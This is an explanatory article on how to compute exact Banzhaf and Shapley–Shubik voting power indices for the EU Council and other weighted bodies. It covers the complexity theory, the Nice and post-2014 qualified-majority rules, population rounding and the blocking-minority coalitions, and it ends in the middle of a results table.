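# Computing exact voting power in bodies of 25 to 27 members: cost, methods and checks

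## What a power index counts

A power index measures how often one member of a voting body decides the outcome. Economists, political scientists and mathematicians compute such indices mostly for bodies whose members have unequal votes, such as shareholders' meetings, the governing boards of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the US electoral college, and the Council of the European Union. The index describes only the voting rule and leaves out alliances, bargaining skill and the agenda, so it cannot predict a particular vote. *Computation of power indices* (Leech, 2002) compares a power index to a price index with fixed weights, which people use to measure inflation even though everyone knows it is inaccurate, because no other index is necessarily better.

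The Council, which supplies most of the examples here, is where ministers from the member states vote on EU law. Some decisions, such as those on taxation and foreign policy, must be unanimous. Most others need a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the population. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table from a University of Luxembourg archive on European integration, shows six members in 1958, 25 from May 2004 and 27 from January 2007. Croatia became the 28th in 2013, and the United Kingdom's departure in 2020 brought the number back to 27. Unanimity was usual in the early years, but each treaty reform moved more subjects to qualified majority, which, according to CVCE, is now the procedure the Council uses most.

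### Votes, quotas and swings

Each member has a weight, the number of votes it casts, and the quota is the total a proposal needs to pass. A coalition is any set of members assumed to vote yes. Everyone else votes no or abstains, which has the same effect when the rule counts only yes votes. A coalition with enough votes to pass the proposal is a winning coalition, and any other is a losing one. If a coalition wins exactly when its total weight reaches the quota, the body is a weighted voting game. The usual notation lists the quota and then the weights, as in [51; 49, 49, 2].

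Leech gives the example of a company in which two shareholders hold 49% each and a third holds 2%. A motion needs more than half the votes. Any two of the three can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the shareholder with 2% has as much power as either of the others. The game [2; 1, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions, so it is equivalent for measuring power.

Voting power depends on the quota as well as the weights. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, illustrate this with a committee of three whose weights are fixed at 4, 2 and 1. At a quota of 4, the largest member is a dictator. At 6, the two larger members must both agree and the smallest has no power. At 7, all three must agree, so they have equal power.

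A member has a swing at a coalition that does not include it if that coalition loses but would win if the member joined. A member with no swings is a null player, meaning its vote never changes the outcome.

The standard real example of a null player is Luxembourg in the Council of 1958. West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each and Luxembourg had 1, a total of 17, and the quota was 12. Luxembourg could decide a vote only if the other states in favour held exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of the others had an even number of votes. It had no power even though its share of the votes was large for its population. Leech calculates that it had 5.88% of the votes with less than 0.2% of the population, or one vote for 310,000 people, compared with one for about 13.6 million in West Germany.

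*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer 2018) corrects the textbook version. Twelve votes were enough only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. West Germany, France and Italy then had their 12 votes but were only three states, so Luxembourg could turn their defeat into a win by joining them. That is its one swing among the 32 coalitions of the other five members. Luxembourg was therefore a null player when a Commission proposal was required but not in other weighted votes, and a calculation from the weights alone would miss this. Until the end of 1965, every state had a veto in any case.

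### Two ways to count swings

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised a measure of voting power in 1946, with a world assembly of nations in mind, but his work was forgotten. The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at essentially the same measure in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes this history as a series of reinventions by people who had not read each other's work.

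For a body of n members, leave out member i. The others can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. Let ηᵢ be the number of these at which i has a swing. The Banzhaf index of i is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Many authors call this the absolute Banzhaf index to distinguish it from the normalised index, which divides i's swings by the swings of all members together so that the values sum to 1. The normalised index is convenient for tables but can mislead when comparing rules. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, the first member of [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] has a Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a normalised index of 1/3. If the fourth member is given a vote, making the game [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], the first member's Banzhaf index rises to 3/8 while its normalised index falls to 1/4. The first member has more swings, but the total number of swings has grown faster, so reading the normalised index as power would wrongly suggest that the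 change had hurt that member.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had meanwhile come to the subject from game theory. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) contains the index named after them. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time. The member who turns the coalition from losing to winning by joining is pivotal. The n members can join in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each order has exactly one pivotal member. The Shapley–Shubik index of member i is the share of orders in which i is pivotal, so the members' values sum to 1 without rescaling.

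Nobody has to go through the orderings one by one. Take a swing of i at a losing coalition of s members. Those s members can come before i in s! different orders, and the remaining n − s − 1 members can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. So

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all the swings of i. Both indices are built from the same swings. The Banzhaf index gives each of them equal value, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives more to swings at very small or very large coalitions than to those in the middle.

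### Five members, by hand

*Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming* (Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues, 2021) uses a body of five that is small enough to work out on paper. Members A, B, C, D and E have weights 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota is 6. Of the 32 coalitions, 13 win. The right-hand column lists the members whose departure would make the coalition lose. Each member listed for a coalition is one swing, seen from the winning side.

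| Winning coalition | Total weight | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 7 | A, B |
| A C D | 6 | A, C, D |
| A C E | 6 | A, C, E |
| A D E | 6 | A, D, E |
| A B C | 8 | A, B |
| A B D | 8 | A, B |
| A B E | 8 | A, B |
| B C D E | 6 | B, C, D, E |
| A C D E | 7 | A |
| A B C D | 9 | A |
| A B C E | 9 | A |
| A B D E | 9 | A |
| A B C D E | 10 | none |

A appears 11 times in the right-hand column, B five times, and C, D and E three times each. For each member, the other four can form 16 coalitions, so the Banzhaf indices are 11/16 for A, 5/16 for B, and 3/16 each for C, D and E. Banzhaf indices don't have to add up to 1, and these add up to 25/16.

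The Shapley–Shubik index needs the same swings sorted by s, the size of the losing coalition before the member joins. With five members the factor s!(n − s − 1)!/n! is 1/20 for s = 1, 1/30 for s = 2 and 1/20 again for s = 3. (It would be 1/5 for s = 0 or s = 4, but nobody here can win alone and nobody has a veto.)

| Member | Weight | Swings at s = 1 | at s = 2 | at s = 3 | Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
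|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11/16 | 11/25 | 9/20 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5/16 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| C, D, E (each) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3/16 | 3/25 | 7/60 |

The sum for A is 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 9/20, so A is pivotal in 54 of the 120 orderings. B is pivotal in 24, and C, D and E in 14 each.

B has three times the weight of C but less than twice its power on either index. This is because, as the first table shows, B's three votes have the same effect as those of any two small members when A votes yes, and B needs all three small members to win when A votes no. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017) gives the same index values for the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], where B's weight is only a third larger than C's. The weights differ, but the same 13 coalitions win in both games, and an index depends only on which coalitions win.

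Both definitions require only a way to tell whether any given coalition wins, so they also apply to rules that no single set of weights can express. Napel gives the Council's qualified majority as an example.

### Coin flips and common support

Counting all coalitions equally amounts to an assumption about how members vote. Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, gave each index a probability model. In the model for the Banzhaf index, called independence, each member's probability of voting yes is drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The mean of each draw is one half, so every pattern of yes and no votes is equally likely. The Banzhaf index of i is then the probability that i's vote decides the outcome.

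It follows that, under coin flips, the probability that a member ends up on the winning side is 1/2 + βᵢ/2, a relation Penrose already knew. In the body of five, A is on the winning side 27 times in 32 and C 19 times in 32. A null player is still on the winning side half the time by chance.

The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to an assumption Straffin called homogeneity. Each proposal has a popularity p, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and every member independently votes yes with probability p. Leaving out the member whose power is being measured, the probability that s particular members vote yes and the other n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaged over all values of p, this equals s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the factor in the formula above.

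In a body of 27, the two models give very different chances of a nearly unanimous yes vote. With coin flips, 24 or more members vote yes in 3,304 of the 134,217,728 possible patterns, or about one vote in 40,000. With a common random level of support, every number of yes votes from 0 to 27 is equally likely, so 24 or more members vote yes one time in seven. Real Council votes are nearly unanimous far more often than once in 40,000. Petróczy and Csató choose the Shapley–Shubik index partly because they consider member states' preferences similar, so if some countries support a bill, others probably will too.

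Felsenthal and Machover would not accept that reason, because they hold that a measure of the rule itself should contain no information about preferences. They also object that homogeneity makes the voters behave like clones. They think the two indices measure different things. In their view, Penrose and Banzhaf wanted to measure influence, the chance of changing what the body decides, whereas Shapley and Shubik wanted to measure a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. A product safety law is not such a prize, because it also binds the states that voted against it.

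The clone objection is weaker than it looks, because the Shapley–Shubik index can also be derived from coin flips. Suppose the members vote aloud in random order until one vote settles the result, for or against. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that a member's chance of casting that vote equals its Shapley–Shubik index exactly when the votes are exchangeable, meaning that a pattern of votes stays equally likely if members trade places in it. Independent coin flips meet that condition. The indices can therefore differ even when the voters behave identically, because "deciding" can mean either casting the vote that settles the result during a roll call or being able to reverse the result once everyone has voted.

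The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices rank the Council's members in the same order. Under the present rule, a larger state can replace a smaller one in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins, and Napel notes that the two indices always agree on the ranking when members are comparable in this way. The sizes of the gaps between members do differ, so a published figure means little unless readers know which index it is and, for Banzhaf, whether it is normalised. Computing the Banzhaf index requires each member's total number of swings, while the Shapley–Shubik index requires that number broken down by coalition size.

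## Why the work doubles with every member

The body of five in the last section has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 coalitions, because each member is either in or out. A sixth member would add 32 more, the same coalitions with the new member included. Each new member therefore doubles the number, and a body of n members has 2ⁿ coalitions. A body of 27 has 134,217,728.

Finding one member's swings in a body of 27 means testing each of the 2²⁶ coalitions of the other 26 members twice, once without the member and once with it. That makes 2²⁷ tests, one for every coalition of the whole body. The resulting list of winning and losing coalitions also contains every other member's swings, so no further tests are needed.

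The Shapley–Shubik index seems to need far more computation, because it is defined using orderings of the members. Twenty-seven members have 27! possible orderings, about 1.09 × 10²⁸. A computer that checked a billion orderings a second would need about 345 billion years to check them all.

The formula in the last section avoids this work by grouping orderings. If 13 particular members come before the pivotal one and the other 13 come after it, a single swing accounts for 13! × 13! orderings, about 3.9 × 10¹⁹. The Shapley–Shubik index therefore needs the same 2²⁷ tests as the Banzhaf index, plus a separate count of swings for each coalition size.

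*Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) mentions that computing the exact Shapley–Shubik index of a 13-member game took about an hour on a standard PC. Thirteen members have 6.2 billion orderings but only 8,192 coalitions, so an hour makes sense only if the program worked through the orderings. At the same pace, a 14th member would have raised the time to about 14 hours.

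### How long a full count takes

The table assumes a computer that deals with a billion coalitions a second.

| Members | Example | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Council, 2004–2006 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 seconds |
| 27 | Council today | 134,217,728 | 0.13 seconds |
| 36 | Council with nine more members | 68,719,476,736 | 69 seconds |
| 51 | US Electoral College | about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
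| 188 | International Monetary Fund, 2016 | about 3.9 × 10⁵⁶ | about 10⁴⁰ years |

Each added member doubles the work, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more members in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

A billion coalitions a second is an optimistic speed for a simple program. On a 3 GHz processor it leaves three clock ticks per coalition, which is not enough to add up 27 populations. The Council's rule also requires a count of states, and for every winning coalition the program has to check which members the coalition cannot lose. If all this takes about 27 steps per coalition, the time rises from 0.13 seconds to 3.6. A slow programming language can make the program a hundred times slower, which brings the time to about six minutes. The program can save time by updating the previous total instead of adding up every population again, and by sharing the work among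 several processor cores. The calculation for 27 members finishes within minutes on any of these assumptions, but none of these speedups makes it feasible for 188.

Listing only the minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member left, doesn't help much either. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (2000) gives their number for the Electoral College, with the weights of the 1990s, as 51,476,401,254,318.

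### NP-hard and #P-complete

Listing is slow, and theorems from the 1990s show that there is probably no formula or other method that computes the index quickly from the weights for every weighted voting game.

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast its running time grows with the length of the input, which is the number of digits needed to write the problem down. If the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, the problem is in the class P and is considered tractable.

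NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that anyone can check quickly. "Does this member have any power?" is in NP because a "yes" can be proved by naming one coalition where the member has a swing and adding up the votes. A "no" has no obvious short proof, since it is a claim about every coalition. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Many famous problems in routing, packing and scheduling are NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

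The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one. A #P-complete problem is as hard as any problem in the class. Counting the solutions also shows whether there are any, so counting is never easier than deciding. Computing a power index is a counting problem because it requires counting swings.

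### The last member and the equal split

The hardness proofs rest on the partition problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Matsui and Matsui (1998) turn any such list into a voting body in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, a report that became a journal article in 2001.

The numbers can be split equally only if their total, M, is even. In that case, we can give each number to one member as its weight, add a last member with weight 1, and set the quota at M/2 + 1, a simple majority of the M + 1 votes. The last member has a swing at a coalition of the others only if that coalition is exactly one vote short of the quota, with M/2 votes. The remaining numbers then also add up to M/2, so the list splits into equal halves. Conversely, any equal split gives the last member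 a swing.

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6, so the quota is 4 and the game is [4; 3, 2, 1, 1]. Since 3 = 2 + 1, the last member has two swings, one when it joins the member with 3 votes and one when it joins the members with 2 and 1. Its Banzhaf index is 2/8.

Now take 5, 2 and 1. They add up to 8 and the game is [5; 5, 2, 1, 1]. No selection from 5, 2 and 1 adds up to 4, so the last member is a null player. (The first member is a dictator here, since it reaches the quota alone and the other three together have only 4 votes.)

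Luxembourg's position in 1958 was the same kind of problem, since it had power only if the votes of some of the other states could add up to exactly 11. With three or five numbers, the answer is easy to see. For a long list of large numbers, a fast way to tell whether the last member has power would also solve the partition problem quickly, and through it every problem in NP.

Voting power can change completely when one member leaves. An example in Matsui and Matsui's survey suits bodies of Council size. Suppose 26 members have 10 votes each, a 27th has 1 vote, and a simple majority of 131 decides. Thirteen of the large members have 130 votes, so the small member can complete a majority. Any 14 of the 27 members win, and the member with 1 vote has exactly as much power as the members with 10. If one large member leaves, the total falls to 251 and a simple majority is 126. Thirteen large members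 now win without the small member, and twelve have only 121 votes with it, so the small member has no power, although its share of the votes has barely changed.

### What the theorems establish

Prasad and Kelly (1990), in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*, proved that deciding whether a member's power index is non-zero is NP-complete and that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete. In the construction above, the last member has one swing for each coalition with exactly half the total, so counting its swings means counting the solutions to the partition problem.

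The proof for the Shapley–Shubik index needs an extra step, because swings at coalitions of different sizes have different values, so their sum does not directly give the number of swings. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) start from lists in which every solution contains the same number of items. For example, the list 4, 3, 2, 1 splits into the equal halves 4 + 1 and 3 + 2, each with two items. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1, 1], each swing of the last member is then worth 2! × 2!/5!, or 1/30, and the member's index is 2/30. Dividing the index by 1/30 gives the number of solutions. Counting the solutions of such lists is #P-complete, so computing the Shapley–Shubik index is too.

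The difficulty also affects the largest members, as a second construction by Matsui and Matsui shows. They put two large members with weights M + 1 and M in front of the list, where M is the list's total, and set the quota at 3M/2 + 1. The largest member then has more power than the second largest exactly when the list splits into equal halves. The list 3, 2, 1 does split, and in the game [10; 7, 6, 3, 2, 1] the two large members have 10 swings and 6. The list 5, 2, 1 does not, and in [13; 9, 8, 5, 2, 1] they have 8 swings each. Deciding whether the two strongest members differ in power is therefore NP-complete for both indices.

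Governments negotiating over voting weights mostly want to know which of two proposals gives them more power. In *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) showed that this is hard to determine in general, even though the answer need not include the value of either index. The comparison is complete for PP, the class of questions that ask whether more than half of all candidates pass a test. PP contains all of NP. Choosing new members is harder still, at least in theory. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik or the Penrose-Banzhaf Power Index* (2024) shows that adding players so that a given player's index changes, or stays the same, is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems whose solutions one could check quickly given instant answers to PP questions.

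### Approximate answers

Approximation is also hard if the error has to be small relative to the true value. Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues note in *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games* (2007) that no fast method can approximate the Shapley–Shubik index within any constant factor unless P = NP. A null player, whose vote never changes the outcome, has an index of exactly zero. An estimate guaranteed to lie between half and twice the true value must therefore be zero for a null player and positive for any other member, so a fast method for computing it would also solve the partition problem quickly.

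This result does not apply when the allowed error is absolute, such as "within 0.01 of the true index". An estimate of 0.004 for a null player, whose true index is zero, meets that condition. Random sampling of coalitions can meet it with little computation for a body of any size, but it cannot show that a very small index is not zero.

Bachrach and colleagues studied methods that can only test whether a given coalition wins, without seeing the voting rule itself. They proved that any such method that makes no random choices needs a number of tests that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, even to get an error only somewhat below 1/√n.

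The idea behind their proof adapts easily to 27 members. Suppose that 14 or more of the first 26 members always win and 12 or fewer always lose, whatever the 27th does. Exactly 13 lose by themselves, but in half of these cases the 27th member's support makes them win. There are 10,400,600 ways to choose 13 members out of 26, so the 27th has 5,200,300 swings and a Banzhaf index of 0.077. But a method that checks 5 million of these cases may happen to pick only those that lose even with the 27th member's support, and it then cannot distinguish the member from a null player. Random sampling of these cases would almost certainly find a swing within a few dozen checks.

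This limit would hold even if P = NP, because it comes from missing information, not computing time. It matters little for the Council, whose rule is public.

### Why 27 members are still easy

The complexity theorems about weighted voting describe how the work grows as bodies get larger without limit, so they don't limit what can be computed for a fixed number of members. A Council of 27 has 134 million coalitions, which a laptop can go through while its user waits. Power indices are often called "NP-hard to compute", which is true of the general problem but is no reason to settle for an estimate in a body of this size.

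Exact computation can also be feasible for large bodies, because the hard cases need large weights as well as many members. If the weights are moderate, many coalitions have the same total, and a program can count them by total weight without visiting each one. The running time then depends mainly on the number of members and the size of the quota. Computer scientists call this pseudo-polynomial time, since it is short when the weights are small but grows tenfold with each digit added to them. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives the fastest such method so far. Its running time for the Banzhaf indices of all members is roughly proportional to the quota times the logarithm of the quota.

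The Electoral College and the IMF, the two rows of the table that look hopeless, show the difference this makes. Matsui and Matsui's survey reports that computing exact indices for the Electoral College took a few minutes on a 1990s engineering workstation. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, computed the exact Banzhaf indices of all 188 members in under 3 seconds and the Shapley–Shubik indices in under 7 minutes on a laptop processor. He also counted the winning coalitions under the IMF's 85% rule, a total with 52 digits.

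Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, show that if the weights take only k different values, the time grows no faster than nᵏ, so a body with two kinds of members is easy at any size. The problem is also easy if each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, as in [22; 18, 9, 4, 2, 1]. It becomes NP-hard again if each weight need only exceed the sum of the smaller ones excluding the next largest. The weights in their proof triple from one pair of members to the next, so in a body of 27 the heaviest member would have more than half a million times the votes of the lightest.

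For weights with no helpful pattern, Aziz and Paterson name a method by Klinz and Woeginger as the fastest exact one. Its time grows like n² × 2ⁿᐟ², so the exponential part doubles with every two members added instead of every one. At a billion steps a second, the method would take about two minutes for the Electoral College, but a body of 188 with arbitrary weights would still take too long to compute.

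The Council has few members, but their weights are very large if each weight is the member's exact population. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the 65% quota is about 290 million. A table with one entry for every total up to that quota would be more than twice as long as the list of all 134 million coalitions.

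## Turning the Council's voting rules into a computable test

To count swings, a program needs a test that takes any coalition and returns win or lose. The EU treaties set percentages and conditions, but these become a test only when combined with a list of members and their populations. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Analysis of QM Rules in the Draft Constitution for Europe*, call the voting article of the EU's draft constitution a "scheme" rather than a rule. Two correct calculations for "the Council of 27" can differ because they use population figures from different years.

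### The Nice rule

The Treaty of Nice gave every state a fixed number of votes, which the Council used from November 2004.

| Votes | States |
|---|---|
| 29 | Germany, France, United Kingdom, Italy |
| 27 | Spain, Poland |
| 14 | Romania |
| 13 | Netherlands |
| 12 | Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Portugal |
| 10 | Austria, Bulgaria, Sweden |
| 7 | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Slovakia |
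| 4 | Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovenia |
| 3 | Malta |

These add up to 345. Without Romania and Bulgaria, which joined in 2007, the total is 321. A coalition had to pass three tests:

- It had at least 232 of the 321 votes in the Council of 25, or 255 of the 345 in the Council of 27.
- It contained a majority of the states, so 13 of 25 or 14 of 27.
- Its states had at least 62% of the EU's population.

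The CVCE table has the same two vote quotas and shows two variations that can cause errors in the calculation. When the Council did not act on a Commission proposal, 17 of 25 or 18 of 27 states had to agree. For its first six months, the Council of 25 used an older set of weights, with a quota of 88 votes. The population test applied only if a member state asked for a check, but power calculations assume that a state always asks.

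The Treaty of Nice contains two different quotas for the Council of 27. One passage sets the quota at 258 votes, and a declaration a few pages later implies 255, so some studies use 258, although the Council used 255. Felsenthal and Machover also choose 255, citing an insider's account that the heads of government agreed the declaration last, after four days of talks, and did not notice the earlier figure.

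Under this rule, the vote threshold alone decides the outcome for nearly all coalitions. In the Council of 27, the 13 states with the most votes have 257 in total and the top 12 have only 245, so any coalition that reaches the required 255 votes has at least 13 members. Of these coalitions, the majority-of-states test can reject only those with exactly 13 members. There are 16 of them: the top 13 states, and the 15 coalitions formed by replacing one of the five 12-vote states with one of the three 10-vote states. In the Council of 25, the same test rejects 664 coalitions that have enough votes.

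The population test has slightly more effect. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had 87 votes in the Council of 25, three short of the 90 needed to block, but their 44% of the population was enough. Germany and Italy had 29 votes each, and Felsenthal and Machover calculate a Banzhaf index of 0.055052 for Germany and 0.055048 for Italy. Germany's 25 million extra people therefore gave it only about 70 more swings in 16.8 million coalitions.

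The treaty protocol in *Qualified Majority Vote (Transitional Provisions)* kept the Nice weights in force until 31 October 2014. After the present rule began, any member could until 31 March 2017 still ask for a vote to be held under them.

### The rule since 2014

The present rule has no negotiated votes. For a coalition of k states with P inhabitants, a Council of 27 needs only this test:

The coalition wins if k ≥ 24, or if k ≥ 15 and P is at least 65% of the EU's population.

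The 15 comes from the requirement of 55% of the states, since 55% of 27 is 14.85. The treaty also sets a floor of fifteen states. This makes no difference for 27 members, but 55% of 25 rounds up to 14, so a test for 25 members under the present rule must include the floor. The 24 comes from the blocking-minority rule, under which at least four states must oppose a proposal to stop it, so a proposal opposed by only three passes whatever their population.

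Counting the states first saves time, because the population test is then needed for only 47,047,260 of the 134,217,728 coalitions. Of the rest, 87,167,164 have 14 members or fewer and always lose, and 3,304 have 24 or more and always win.

Petróczy and Csató write the rule as a combination of three weighted games, "(population and 15 states) or 24 states". They incorrectly add that "population and (15 states or 24 states)" is equivalent. Any group of 24 states contains at least 15, so the second version is just the double majority without the blocking-minority rule. In *Dimension of the Lisbon Voting Rules in the EU Council*, Kurz and Napel (2015) give the correct rearrangement, which for 27 members is "15 states and (population or 24 states)". The error does not affect Petróczy and Csató's results, because they leave the blocking-minority rule out of their calculations.

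As under Nice, a stricter majority applies when the Council does not act on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. For these votes, EUR-Lex's *Article 238* (2016) requires 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, with the same 65% of the population.

### Populations and rounding

The Council updates its population figures every January, using the data Eurostat had at the end of the previous September. Petróczy and Csató take the 2022 figures from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022), divide each population by 10,000 and round to the nearest whole number. The last column shows the resulting weights.

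| State | Population | Share | Weight in units of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83,203,320 | 18.59% | 8,320 |
| France | 67,842,582 | 15.16% | 6,784 |
| Italy | 59,607,184 | 13.32% | 5,961 |
| Spain | 47,432,805 | 10.60% | 4,743 |
| Poland | 37,654,247 | 8.41% | 3,765 |
| Romania | 19,038,098 | 4.25% | 1,904 |
| Netherlands | 17,734,036 | 3.96% | 1,773 |
| Belgium | 11,631,136 | 2.60% | 1,163 |
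| Greece | 10,603,810 | 2.37% | 1,060 |
| Czechia | 10,545,457 | 2.36% | 1,055 |
| Sweden | 10,440,000 | 2.33% | 1,044 |
| Portugal | 10,352,042 | 2.31% | 1,035 |
| Hungary | 9,689,010 | 2.16% | 969 |
| Austria | 8,967,500 | 2.00% | 897 |
| Bulgaria | 6,838,937 | 1.53% | 684 |
| Denmark | 5,864,667 | 1.31% | 586 |
| Finland | 5,541,241 | 1.24% | 554 |
| Slovakia | 5,434,712 | 1.21% | 543 |
| Ireland | 5,060,004 | 1.13% | 506 |
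| Croatia | 3,862,305 | 0.86% | 386 |
| Lithuania | 2,805,998 | 0.63% | 281 |
| Slovenia | 2,107,180 | 0.47% | 211 |
| Latvia | 1,875,757 | 0.42% | 188 |
| Estonia | 1,331,796 | 0.30% | 133 |
| Cyprus | 904,700 | 0.20% | 90 |
| Luxembourg | 643,648 | 0.14% | 64 |
| Malta | 520,971 | 0.12% | 52 |
| Total | 447,533,143 | | 44,751 |

The test should use the populations rather than the percentages, which are only indicative. For example, the Council's table lists Hungary at 2.17%, although its population figures give just under 2.165%, which rounds to 2.16%. The population threshold is 65% of the total, or 290,896,542.95, so a coalition must represent at least 290,896,543 people.

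*Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025) gives the population figures for 2026. Its published threshold of 293,905,933 is slightly too low, because 65% of the total population of 452,162,974 is 293,905,933.1. The difference could matter only for a coalition with exactly 293,905,933 inhabitants, and quite possibly none exists.

Rounding populations keeps the weights small for methods that count coalitions by total weight. A program that visits every coalition doesn't need small weights, so it can use unrounded populations.

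Rounding to units of 10,000 shifts each state's population by at most 5,000 people, so a coalition's total is off by at most 27 × 5,000 = 135,000. Rounding the quota can add another 5,000. Rounding therefore cannot change the result for any coalition more than 140,000 people (about 0.03% of the EU's population) from the threshold. With the 2022 figures, the errors partly cancel, and no coalition's total is more than 48,022 too low or 24,879 too high.

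Rounding still changes whether some coalitions win, probably several thousand, because coalitions' total populations near the threshold are only about two people apart on average. Petróczy and Csató call their indices exact to distinguish them from simulated ones, and they are exact for the rounded weights (8,320, 6,784 and so on). Kurz and Napel object that rounding, even to thousands, means analysing "'wrong' rules". They also calculated the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce the population test exactly for the 28 members of 2014, which add up to 29,265,662, against a population of 507 million. Weights in units of 10,000 add up to only about 50,000, so they cannot reproduce the test.

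Rounding the populations changes the indices very little. Cyprus has about 384,000 more people than Malta, and its Shapley–Shubik index is 0.06 percentage points higher. At that rate, a rounding error of 5,000 people changes the index by about 0.001 percentage points, which is less than one unit in the last digit Petróczy and Csató print.

Some published tables use coarser units. Felsenthal and Machover count population in units of 100,000, which gives Luxembourg (448,300 people) and Malta (397,300) the same weight, 4, and so the same index. The choice of data can matter more than the unit. Felsenthal and Machover use a Eurostat estimate for January 2003, which puts the population of the 25 states at 453.3 million. According to vLex's *Council of Ministers*, the official total when the Nice rule took effect was 458.6 million, with a threshold of 284.331 million.

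### The 21 coalitions

Most studies of the Council drop the blocking-minority rule. The number of coalitions it affects is small enough to check by hand.

The rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states changes the result only when three states or fewer oppose a proposal and have more than 35% of the population, which is at least 156,636,601 people with the 2022 figures. Germany and France, the two largest states, together have 33.75%, so the opposing group must have exactly three states.

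| Pair | Combined population | Third state needs at least | Third states that are large enough | Trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 151,045,902 | 5,590,699 | Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Czechia, Sweden, Portugal, Hungary, Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark | 14 |
| Germany, Italy | 142,810,504 | 13,826,097 | Spain, Poland, Romania, Netherlands | 4 |
| Germany, Spain | 130,636,125 | 26,000,476 | Poland | 1 |
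| France, Italy | 127,449,766 | 29,186,835 | Spain, Poland | 2 |

Counting each trio once gives 21, the number Petróczy and Csató report. France, Spain and Poland come closest among the remaining combinations of large states, with 34.2%.

Finland misses the first row by 49,458 people. When populations are rounded to units of 100,000, whether Finland qualifies depends on how the program sets the quota. The rounded weights add up to 4,473, and the 24 states other than Germany, France and Finland have 2,908 of that. Taking 65% of the rounded total and rounding up gives a quota of 2,908, so these 24 states pass the population test. Rounding the official threshold instead gives 2,909, so they fail.

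The number of trios also changes from year to year. Petróczy and Csató mention 22 with the 2023 data, while the same hand count with the 2026 figures gives 20 because Denmark has dropped out.

When a trio opposes a proposal, the other 24 states have too little population but win because of the blocking-minority rule. Leaving the rule out turns that coalition into a losing one, which creates false swings and hides real ones:

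- Without the rule, each of the three opponents seems to have a swing, because its joining would make 25 states with enough population. With the rule the 24 states have already won, so the swing doesn't exist. In the Shapley–Shubik formula, a swing at a coalition of 24 counts 24! × 2!/27!, which is 1/8,775.
- With the rule, each of the 24 supporters has a swing, because the other 23 lose without it. A swing at a coalition of 23 counts 23! × 3!/27!, which is 1/70,200.

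Each trio therefore shifts 3/8,775 (equal to 24/70,200) from the opponents to the supporters. If there are m trios and a state belongs to t of them, including the rule changes its Shapley–Shubik index by (m − 9t)/70,200 and its number of swings by m − 2t. With m = 21, the results are as follows.

| States | Trios (t) | Shapley–Shubik index without the rule | Change, in percentage points | Change in swings |
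|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19 | 17.87% | −0.214 | −17 |
| France | 16 | 13.60% | −0.175 | −11 |
| Italy | 7 | 11.69% | −0.060 | +7 |
| Spain, Poland | 4 | 9.15%, 6.84% | −0.021 | +13 |
| Romania, Netherlands | 2 | 3.83%, 3.61% | +0.004 | +17 |
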